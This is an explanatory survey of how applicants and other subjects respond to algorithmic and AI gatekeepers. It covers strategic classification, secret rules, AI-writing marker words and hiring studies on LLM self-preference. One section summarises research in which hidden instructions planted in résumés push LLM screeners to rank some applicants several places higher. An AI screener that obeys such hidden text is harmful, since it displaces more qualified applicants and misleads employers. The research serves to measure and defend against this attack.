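Replacing the human with GPT-4o reduced applications by 3.2 percentage points among men (p = 0.048) and 4.6 points among women (p = 0.010). When the human made the final decision, neither group's decline was statistically significant. When GPT-4o made the final decision after receiving advice from a human, the decline was significant only for women.

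Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the deterrent effect is stronger for women. They have reasonable evidence of a decline in both sexes but weak evidence that the declines differ. The gap is only 1.4 points, and the reported p-values imply that chance could easily produce it. The effect on the applicant pool was also small. The number of applicants fell from 396 to 350, and women's share fell from 49.7% to 48.6%.

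Willingness to compete made a clearer difference. Before writing their applications, participants chose between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament that paid four times as much to the best of four. Among those who avoided the tournament, switching from human to GPT-4o evaluation reduced the application rate from 20.3% to 15.8% for men and from 23.4% to 19.2% for women. Men who chose the tournament applied at nearly the same rate under every evaluation method. Women who chose it applied less often when GPT-4o alone evaluated them (50.0% compared with 55.4%), but this group had only 184 women and the drop was not statistically significant.

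The researchers also told some participants that evaluators would see their gender and others that they would not. This had no detectable effect on applications, although the confidence intervals included differences of several percentage points.

Because everyone wrote an application before deciding whether to apply, the researchers could also score the people who did not apply. Women who had avoided the tournament expected an average score of 5.9 out of 10 from GPT-4o and received 6.2, the highest of the four groups. Men who had chosen the tournament expected 6.8 and received 4.7, yet they applied far more often. So the people most willing to be scored by the model were not the ones it rated highest. A high rating is only a rough guide to ability, because evaluators' scores correlated weakly with performance on the sums.

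Field evidence on gender suggests the opposite. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in technology recruitment, where the prospect of AI assessment could more than double the proportion of women among the top applicants. Many women in those experiments expected AI to be less prejudiced than a human recruiter. Applicants may also have drawn conclusions about the employer from its use of AI, which they could not do in the online experiment. The effect on women's applications probably depends on how fair they expect a human recruiter to be, so neither result should be generalised to all employers.

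### Why a gatekeeper's records miss the people who stay away

A gatekeeper's records cover only the people who applied, so they can show how it treated applicants but not how many people it deterred. Suppose 500 of 1,000 eligible people in a group apply, and the gatekeeper passes 50. The next year, after hearing that a model does the screening, only 250 apply and it passes 25. The pass rate is 10% both times. The employer can see that applications have halved but can't tell from this whether the model deterred people, because a smaller graduating class or a better offer from a rival could have the same effect.

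Changes in pass rates can also be misleading. A group's pass rate falls if its strongest candidates have other options and leave first, which makes its members look less able than they are. The rate rises if the weakest leave first, and the gatekeeper then looks more welcoming. Horowitz and colleagues warn of an "illusion of fairness", in which a classifier meets every fairness test on its applicants only because it has deterred the groups that would have made the tests hard to meet.

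Retraining cannot supply the missing data on people who don't apply, because the new data also come only from applicants. Admitting some rejected applicants at random would expose mistakes about those applicants, but not about people who never applied. An employer needs outside information, such as the number of eligible people in each group or a survey of those who considered the job and decided against it. It could also randomly vary whether a person or a model does the screening, tell candidates which before they apply, and compare how many apply in each case. This would give a good estimate of how many people the model deters, but not of how able they are, since they submit no application to score.

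## Subjects that change themselves to pass

Applicants who expect a rejection can change their application rather than stay away. Rewriting a CV takes an evening, or a few minutes with a language model.

Researchers call the study of this behaviour strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model and begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

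### The standard model

The model is a game in which the operator moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each subject on the basis of its features. A subject with features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). It chooses the features that give it the most benefit after subtracting the cost:

Δ(x) = argmax_y [f(y) − c(x, y)].

A subject receives a payoff of 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected. A rejected subject changes if it can gain acceptance by giving up less than 2 in payoff, and it chooses the change that requires giving up the least. Subjects that already pass stay as they are.

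The operator expects subjects to change their features to pass, so it looks for the rule that makes the most correct decisions after those changes, rather than the rule that best fits the original data. This means choosing the rule f that maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where x is the subject's original features, Δ(x) is the features after the subject changes them, and h(x) is the correct decision given x.

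How hard it is to find the best rule depends on what it costs subjects to change their features. Sometimes each set of features has its own price, so that moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For such cases, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to locally best rules, which no small adjustment would improve. Both intractability results rest on standard assumptions in complexity theory and concern worst cases, so an operator may still find a good rule in practice.

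Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs of gaming were somewhat wrong. The data were real but the gaming was simulated, which is typical of the field. In the conference tutorial *Strategic ML*, Rosenfeld (2024) describes the field's experiments as semi-synthetic and lists the model's many assumptions, including that the rule is public, that everyone faces the same known costs, that subjects respond rationally, and that changing a feature never changes what the subject deserves.

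### An example with a pass mark

Suppose that 100 people have true scores spread evenly between 50 and 100, and that those with true scores of 70 or more are qualified. Each person is willing to raise their measured score by up to 10 points to pass. If the pass mark is 70, everyone with a true score from 60 to 70 raises their measured score to 70, and 20 unqualified people pass.

Raising the pass mark to 80 restores the old cutoff at a true score of 70. People who truly score below 70 would have to raise their scores by more than 10 points, which would outweigh the benefit of passing, so they give up. Those who truly score between 70 and 80 raise their scores to 80. The gatekeeper now passes exactly the 60 qualified people, but someone who truly scores 70 gains nothing overall, because raising the score by 10 points uses up the full benefit of passing.

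| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail | Average cost of passing for a qualified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 85 | 0 | 10 | 3.8 |

People spend a total of 100 on extra points whether the pass mark is 70 or 80, but all of that spending is by unqualified people at 70 and by qualified people at 80.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the figure in the last column the social burden. It is the minimum each qualified person would have to spend to pass, averaged over all qualified people, whether or not they spend it. They prove that any rule more accurate than the best rule designed without gaming in mind also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that looking more qualified always costs more, which holds in the example.

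An operator can therefore defend any pass mark from 70 to 80 in this example, but the most accurate mark is the worst for qualified people. Milli and colleagues describe an aid organisation that uses a model to allocate help after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change how they appear to the model, but every false claim uses up scarce aid, so a mark in the middle may be best. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising the mark gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new rule.

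The example also shows how gaming changes the population the operator sees. With a mark of 80, nobody has an observed score between 70 and 80, and 20 people score exactly 80. Real data would be less tidy, but a cluster just above the mark with a gap below it is a warning sign of gaming.

### Groups with unequal costs

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops the assumption that changing oneself to pass is equally hard for everyone. Its main example is the SAT, an American university admissions test. Wealthier families can more easily pay for preparation courses and repeat attempts.

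Suppose that in the pass-mark example a point costs 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. Members of A will then gain up to 20 points to pass, and members of B up to 10. A mark of 80 sorts B correctly but lets in members of A whose true scores are as low as 60. A mark of 90 sorts A correctly but keeps out members of B whose true scores are between 70 and 80. At 85, the gatekeeper makes some of both errors.

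No single mark is right for both groups, and the errors always favour A. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever one group has lower costs and the operator cannot set separate rules, the best available rules accept some unqualified members of the low-cost group, reject some qualified members of the high-cost group, or do both. Separate marks would remove the errors in the example, but operators can rarely treat people differently by group, especially where the law protects the group.

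Subsidising the group with higher costs can harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose the operator is more concerned about rejecting qualified people than about accepting unqualified ones, and has set the mark at 80. A subsidy then cuts B's cost to 0.5 a point. Both groups can now gain 20 points, so the operator raises the mark to 90 and sorts everyone correctly. Someone in B who truly scores 75 used to pay 5 to reach 80 and now pays 7.5 to reach 90. Someone in B who truly scores 85 used to pay nothing and now pays 2.5. Nobody in B is better off than before the subsidy, and A is worse off too. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, though not that they are common. The harm comes from the higher mark, so a subsidy would help B if the operator left the mark alone.

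One group can also face a heavier burden than another even when raising a score is equally hard for both. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold to guard against gaming therefore burdens creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers had to assume how hard each point is to gain, so the size of the extra burden is uncertain.

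### What decides between gaming and improvement

The analysis so far treats every change as gaming. If people in the pass-mark example gained their points by learning the subject, those who moved from 60 to 70 would deserve to pass. Raising the mark to 80 would make them give up instead of learning.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) treat the difference between gaming and improvement as one of cause and effect. They imagine a software company whose model favours applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without improving their skill. The company's past data might show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

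A rule can encourage improvement even when it relies on features that do not cause the target quality. A score on a coding test does not make anyone a better programmer, but learning to program may be the easiest way to raise it. Whether a rule encourages improvement depends on which actions affect the feature and how much effort each takes. Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships among the variables. Training a gatekeeper only to predict well does not reward it for getting those relationships right.

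*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an operator can get people to put in real effort instead of gaming the screen. In one example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and students can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the two count equally, studying raises it more, because it adds 4 points in total and either shortcut adds 3.

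If an hour of study added only 1 point to each piece of work, no weighting would encourage studying, because a student could divide the hour equally between the two tricks and gain 1.5 points on both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an operator cannot encourage a kind of effort if subjects can get better features by putting that effort into something else. If they cannot, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to encourage it.

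Operators have a reason to combine features that are easy to fake separately but hard to fake together. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply this idea to restaurants on a review site. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both the ratings and the number of visitors. The operator still has to know what each trick costs, and that can change. A new tool can make fake reviews cheaper, for example.

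### Learning a hidden rule

Many operators keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. A rejected applicant can change one thing and try again. People can also compare results. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to work out how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Others buy advice, as families do from SAT preparation companies, or read published research about the features a gatekeeper uses.

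SCHUFA uses a secret algorithm to score people's credit in Germany. A platform called OpenSCHUFA asked the public to donate their data so that it could reverse-engineer the algorithm. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites this campaign as an anecdote about how people respond to secrecy. The campaign is good evidence that people will organise to learn a hidden rule, but not that they will succeed or go on to game it.

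Knowledge gained this way is usually incomplete. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) lists several reasons, including that the rule may be too complex to understand and that people may not know how one feature affects another. Even when a rule is published, people can misjudge how much weight it gives to each feature, a hypothesis supported by user studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024). People who misjudge the weights put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can help or harm the operator.

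Many subjects imitate others instead of working out the rule themselves. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that imitation can reduce the damage to a classifier's accuracy. It also points out that most models of strategic behaviour stop after one response, so they leave out what happens when an operator keeps retraining the classifier.

### When secrecy hurts the gatekeeper

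Ghalme and colleagues show that an operator who has already allowed for gaming often does worse by also hiding the rule. They define the price of opacity as the gatekeeper's error rate when subjects respond to their estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when subjects respond to the true rule. If the price is positive, the operator would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

In the pass-mark example, a small misunderstanding can cause many qualified people to be rejected. Suppose the true mark is 80 but everyone believes it is 79. People who truly score between 69 and 79 raise their scores to 79 at most, and all of them fail. Those between 79 and 80 think they already pass, so they stay where they are and fail too. The gatekeeper therefore rejects all 20 qualified people who would have moved up to 80 had they known the mark. Yet only two of the 100 people have a true score between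 79 and 80, the range where the real and imagined marks give different results.

Guessing the pass mark too high does less harm than guessing it too low. If everyone believes the mark is 81, the two people with scores between 70 and 71 give up, and the other qualified people pass after changing themselves slightly more than necessary.

Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition under which secrecy is certain to make the gatekeeper less accurate. Some people would pass if they knew the rule but fail because they do not. The condition is that their share of the population is more than twice the gatekeeper's error rate under a public rule. Rejecting these people is a mistake if they are qualified and a correction if they are not. The unqualified ones would be wrongly accepted under a public rule, so their share of the population cannot exceed that rule's error rate. If the whole group is more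 than twice that size, most of its members must be qualified, so secrecy causes more errors than it corrects. In the example, the group is 20% of the population and the public rule produces no errors, so the condition holds.

Keeping the pass mark secret can still help an operator who has made no allowance for gaming. If the mark is 70 and everyone believes it is 69, people who game the rule stop at 69 and fail, while all qualified people pass without extra effort. But this depends on people guessing too low. If they believed the mark was 71, most of those who would have gamed a public mark of 70 would still pass.

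The researchers tested the idea on 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending platform. Simulated borrowers estimated the rule from a sample of other applicants and their outcomes, then adjusted features such as their number of credit inquiries. With small samples, secrecy raised the gatekeeper's error rate by about 9 percentage points. Even when each borrower had seen 4,096 examples, the increase was about 4 points. These figures may be too high for real borrowers, because the simulated ones treated their estimates as exact. A cautious person unsure of the mark would aim above it, which the pass-mark example suggests is much safer than falling short.

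Secrecy also favours the well connected. In the Prosper simulations, when borrowers had few examples to learn from, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the deserving borrowers who would have passed under a public one. One borrower in the data's social network would have got a loan on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion from their results, changed her application and was refused too.

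### Words that mark AI writing

In March and April 2024, several studies named words that had become suspiciously common in academic writing since the launch of ChatGPT, including "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". Authors then had a reason to avoid these words, because readers might take them as signs of machine-written text.

The selection pressure here probably comes more from human readers and reviewers than from trained models, so the case is better evidence of how subjects respond when a feature becomes known than of how AI gatekeepers work. An author who deletes "delve" from a machine-written abstract is gaming the judgment, because the abstract is still machine-written.

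Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million papers posted to the online research archive arXiv between 2018 and 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and other well-known signs of AI writing began to decline in April 2024. The use of "significant", which the same researchers had linked to ChatGPT in a less widely cited paper, kept rising. They suggest the word is too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

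*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 marker words from an earlier study for two more years. It covered the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, up to 2026. By 2024, 11 of the 17 words had more than doubled from their 2021–2022 average, while five ordinary connecting words had stayed level or declined. By 2026, only six of the 17 were more than double that average.

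| Uses per 10,000 words in CHI papers | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" followed the same path as "delve". Papers about language models quoting their output don't fully explain the rise. In 2024, "delve" appeared 0.59 times per 10,000 words in papers that never mentioned language models and 0.76 times in those that did. According to the paper's discussion, seven of the 11 words that had doubled by 2024 later fell below their starting level. At most four of the 11 could then still be doubled, so the count of six must include at least two words that rose later, although the text describes the six as words that had stayed high.

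### Did the authors change, or the models?

The words may have declined because authors removed them or because newer language models stopped producing them. An earlier study by Leiter and colleagues attributed the decline of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, and that authors would also have needed time to start using a new model. This is a good argument against GPT-4o as the original cause, but it does not rule out an earlier update to ChatGPT.

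They also asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model in the same family, to revise abstracts, and it still increased the use of such words. When told to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", it used them less but did not stop using them. So at least one newer model still added these words, and authors could easily reduce them by changing the instructions.

Kosch and colleagues favour the other explanation. They argue that authors hiding their use of AI would have abandoned all the known marker words, and only some declined. This is not decisive, because authors might avoid only the most notorious words. But the continued rise of "underscore" is evidence against deliberate avoidance, since researchers had also named it as a marker. The timing of the conference papers does not settle the question. Authors submit them in September of the year before the conference, so the first ones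 written after the spring of 2024 also came after the release of GPT-4o.

Most likely, authors began using the words less in 2024, and changes in the models contributed more to the decline by 2026. Developers may have made their models use the words less because users disliked them, which would also be a response to the publicity, but neither study has evidence about developers' reasons. Researchers could test directly whether the models changed by giving the same abstracts to models released in different years and comparing how often each one adds the words.

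A detector that relied on the vocabulary of 2024 would miss much of the AI-assisted writing of 2026. Geng and Trotta recommend counting more common words instead, such as "is" and "are", which have been declining in abstracts and which few authors think to disguise. Such counts can reveal a trend across thousands of papers, but they are much less useful to a gatekeeper judging a single short text.

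## Job applications: from keywords to model-written text

Job applications are short texts too. Even before language models, employers' software scored them by their wording, so applicants had a reason to choose words that would score well. Today one language model may write an application and another may score it. This changes which features help an applicant and how much an employer can learn from those features.

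### Keyword matching

Older applicant tracking systems, the programs in which employers store and sort applications, mostly look for exact words. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) reduces their behaviour to a single rule. If Kⱼ is the set of required terms in job advertisement j and K_c is the set of terms in candidate c's résumé, the candidate goes forward when

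|K_c ∩ Kⱼ| ≥ κ,

which means that the two sets share at least κ terms.

Suppose an advertisement contains ten required terms and an application needs κ = 6 matches to pass. An accountant who has all ten skills but describes five of them in other words has five matches and fails. Someone who has four of the skills but copies out the whole list has ten matches and passes. If the accountant copied the list too, that would correct one of the gatekeeper's errors, but once every applicant copies it, the rule passes everyone.

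The belief that copying terms from a job posting gets applicants past real employers' software rests largely on career advice and anecdote. Researchers cannot get the logs of commercial systems for controlled study, so *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) uses synthetic résumés to compare keyword screening with a method that matches meaning.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested how language models rated a résumé with no relevant experience for a finance job, with and without added finance terms that made little sense in context. Grok-fast rated the stuffed version 92 out of 100 and the plain version 15. The added terms made no difference for ChatGPT-fast or Gemini-fast, and ChatGPT-fast described the stuffed résumé as a satirical or incoherent imitation of finance experience. Keyword stuffing can therefore still work on some language models. ChatGPT-fast and Gemini-fast might still respond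 to keywords worked in more carefully.

*Decision Traces* (2026) uses the résumés and later performance of insurance sales agents to examine whether the keywords are worth looking for. Of 3,597 keywords, 70% were associated with worse performance. Agents with the median keyword had about three-quarters the odds of success of agents without it. Agents with more keywords also produced slightly less, and the paper suggests that some had padded their résumés to get past the filter.

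The correlation of −0.09 between the number of keywords and production is weak evidence of padding. It accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and it could be distorted because only people who got the job have a performance record. If the company accepted applicants with few keywords only when they impressed it in other ways, keywords would look harmful among its agents even if they were useful among applicants.

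### Models that prefer their own writing

A language model can recognise a skill under another name, so applicants should no longer fail for using a synonym. But the model may also rate text it wrote above equivalent text from people or other models, a tendency called self-preference.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether language models favor their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one.

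The researchers measured the bias as the proportion of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the proportion in which it chose the human-written one. After they adjusted for writing quality, using features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the gap was between 67 and 82 percentage points for six of the nine models. A gap of 82 points means the model would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. The gap was 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, both small models, and the smallest model showed no bias of this kind.

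Statistical adjustment can miss things that make a summary better, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges thought the original was better. The bias also persisted when the models only polished the original summaries, which is probably closer to what most applicants ask for. In that case, the gap for the same six models was 47 to 69 points.

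When both summaries came from language models, the results were much less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 and 16 points after adjustment, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. The human judgments showed no statistically significant evidence of self-preference between models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

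Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four candidates from ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with the model's own summaries of the same people. Applicants who used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. The researchers' chart plots these figures as percentage-point differences, so the relative advantage may be larger than "23% to 60% more likely" suggests. The simulation involved no real employers, and a real applicant pool would not contain two versions of every candidate.

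### Reducing self-preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to judge only its quality. Second, they had the evaluator and two small models with little self-preference decide by majority vote.

| Evaluator | Gap in favour of its own summaries (points) | With the instruction | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
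| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The panel cut the gap by more than half for all three models, while the instruction did so only for LLaMA-3.3-70B. However, a panel can reduce bias just by adding noise. If the two extra members chose at random, the gap would halve, but so would any tendency to choose the better summary. An employer would need to check that a panel still picks out good candidates before adopting it.

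Giving the evaluator more information also seems to reduce its preference for certain models' writing. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which every applicant uses AI. They had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates across ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured model gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12 points. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when scored on their CVs alone.

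Some self-preference remained when the CV was present, ranging from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to essentially none for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the worst pairing of models, the choice of writing tool caused weaker candidates to displace about 1.8 of 25 strong ones. Small models that applicants can run free on a laptop ranked last, so people without a paid subscription are at a greater disadvantage.

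Pagan and colleagues traced most of the differences to measurable features of style, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement. Beyond these features, they found little sign of a "fingerprint" that led evaluators to favour a particular writer. Their results are the better guide to a market where everyone uses AI and the evaluator sees the whole application. The much larger gaps in Xu and colleagues' experiment apply most directly when a model judges human-written text without its context.

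Even a small advantage could change the pool if applicants learned which tool was succeeding and switched to it. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which the style of the dominant model becomes entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring. Neither study tested this, since their applicants did not see the results or apply again.

### Hidden instructions in résumés

Some applicants put hidden text in a résumé to influence the model that reads it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changed the rankings of ten synthetic applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified and only one used hidden text, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that applicant about four places higher on average. GPT-4o-mini ranked the applicant between 0.6 and 2.4 places higher, depending on the hidden text.

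The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained hidden text, because the applicants using it were competing for the same top places. An applicant who refuses to use hidden text can still lose out, because résumés that move up the ranking displace others.

In other pools, half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five. The models usually ranked the more experienced group higher, but hidden text sometimes reversed the order. In the most extreme case, with DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised a less experienced applicant by an average of 6.5 places. Such an applicant would average eighth place if ranked only on experience, so a rise of that size means passing most or all of the more experienced candidates.

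Quality-based selection therefore suffered most when manipulation was rare. The experiment did not test whether the ranking would recover if everyone manipulated it, because only one of the two experience groups in the mixed pools used hidden text at a time. The effects may also differ in size for other jobs and larger pools.

### When effort is informative

An employer can learn something from a cover letter even if its content is useless. The economist Michael Spence explained how in 1973 with his theory of signalling. An employer can infer ability from the effort spent on an application only if making that effort is easier for able applicants than for others.

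Suppose a job is worth 10 to any applicant, and the time and effort of writing a tailored letter is a burden of 4 for an able applicant and 12 for a less able one. If the employer considers only people who send a tailored letter, only able applicants will write one. If a language model cuts the burden to 1 for everyone, all of them will send a letter and the employer will be choosing from the whole pool again.

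Letters can still work as a signal when they become easier to write. If the effort per letter fell from 4 to 1 for one group and from 12 to 3 for the other, the employer could restore the old totals by asking for four letters. But if a letter takes everyone the same effort, asking for more of them cannot separate the two groups.

*Performance Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about work samples and other tests. When AI makes these tasks as easy for less able applicants as for able ones, the two groups become indistinguishable, which economists call a pooling equilibrium. The paper recommends replacing routine tasks with creative ones, where ability still makes good work easier. It also notes that AI may help people learn faster, so the pooling would be permanent only if AI's capabilities grew faster than their effect on human learning.

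### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence on signalling comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them. The site's algorithm ranks applicants mostly by reputation and past performance and ignores what they write, so the results are evidence of how employers use proposals, not of how an AI gatekeeper scores them.

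To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal against the job post on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring criteria counted double, but were scored as zero if the proposal was almost identical to another from the same person. The final score ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

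Galdin and Silbert also measured effort as the time between opening a job post and submitting an application, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT. When the same person spent longer on an application, the proposal was usually more tailored. Among applicants who were hired, both effort and tailoring predicted completing the job with a five-star rating.

The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period from late March 2024.

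| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raises the chance of hiring as much as a typical (one standard deviation) increase in score | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of five-star completion for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |

The timing suggests that language models caused the rise in scores. The average score for the same people had been stable, then rose sharply in April 2023, when the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with that tool averaged 11.9. Those that took longer to write scored lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort.

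Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, but the variation no longer helped employers predict who would do the job well. Applicants' effort still predicted whether a job would be completed with a five-star rating, but employers could not observe it. The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards.

The evidence on job quality after ChatGPT is thinner than the rest, because it comes from only 1,659 completed or attempted jobs. Language models may also have changed the coding work itself, so a simple comparison of the two periods cannot separate that change from the effect of losing a signal.

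### Who gains and loses when the signal disappears

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT to isolate the effect of signalling. Each worker knows their own ability and what the job would cost them to do, then chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. That effort produces a tailoring score, with some random error. Employers see the price, the score and the worker's profile, estimate the worker's ability, and hire whoever offers the best expected value. As in Spence's theory, effort is easier for more able workers.

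The fitted model gave estimates of each worker's ability and costs. Employers would pay about $52 more for a one-standard-deviation increase in ability. The score's correlation with ability was 0.55, while reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they had better alternatives.

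When the researchers then simulated the same market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect also depended on how cheaply a worker could do the job.

| Change in the chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

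Able workers with high costs lose most because they can no longer justify a high price. Less able workers with high costs gain most in percentage terms, but from a very low starting point. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total gains from the market fall by 4%. Employers hire less able people but pay them less, so they are better off by less than 1%. Employers therefore have little financial reason to repair the signal, even though more able workers would benefit.

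These losses are simulated, and their size depends on the simulation's assumptions. Proposals in the simulation carry no information, whereas real employers in 2024 still paid something for tailoring. The simulated employers also have no new source of information. The researchers inferred ability partly from effort, so "ability" here means whatever quality makes effort on a proposal worthwhile.

Real employers did turn to other information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a separate study of Freelancer.com, also found that cover letters had become less informative. Employers responded by giving more weight to past work on the site, and the study found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. This suggests that employers can replace some of the lost information, at least where they can see a work history. Newcomers have no history to show, and their share of applications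 in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 13% to 21%.

### When differences in polish hide differences in ability

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask how an employer should choose when some people are much better than others at producing impressive applications. As in strategic classification, the employer announces a rule and applicants respond to it. Each applicant has an observable quality z, such as credentials and work history, and a latent quality x that the employer cannot see. The applicant submits a report r about x, which could be a cover letter or a take-home task. Exaggerating costs

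c((r − x)₊ / θ),

where (r − x)₊ is the amount of exaggeration and θ is the applicant's skill at manipulation. A job is worth 1 to every applicant, and the employer has a fixed number of places.

The main theorem requires several assumptions:

- Among people with the same observable quality, skill at manipulation is unrelated to latent quality and adds nothing to job performance.
- Higher latent quality never makes an applicant less valuable, and higher observable quality makes an applicant more valuable on average.
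- Honest reports cost nothing, and each further bit of exaggeration costs more than the last.
- Skill at manipulation becomes ever more spread out among people with the same observable quality, so that any range of fixed width eventually contains almost none of them.

Under these conditions, the benefit of using reports shrinks to zero and the best hiring rule approaches a ranking by observable quality. Qian and Yu call this strategic feature collapse. Earlier work reached a similar conclusion for simple weighted scores, but the new theorem covers every rule, including those that admit some applicants at random.

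A wider spread in θ can make a required report worse at separating applicants by quality. For example, suppose latent quality x runs from 0 to 10 and the cost of reporting r is the square of (r − x)/θ. An applicant will exaggerate by up to θ to get the job, so they can meet any requirement up to x + θ. If θ is spread evenly from 1 to 11, a required report of 11 admits everyone with a latent quality of 10 and essentially nobody with a latent quality of 0. If θ runs from 1 to 101, no single requirement can separate the two groups' pass rates by more than 10 percentage points. If it runs from 1 to 1,001, the largest possible difference is one point.

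If a tool instead added 100 to everyone's θ, the employer could raise the requirement by 100 and admit the same people as before. In this model, reports lose their value because people differ in their skill with the tools, not because the tools are good. Equal access to the same AI might even preserve some information, as long as exaggerating still had some downside.

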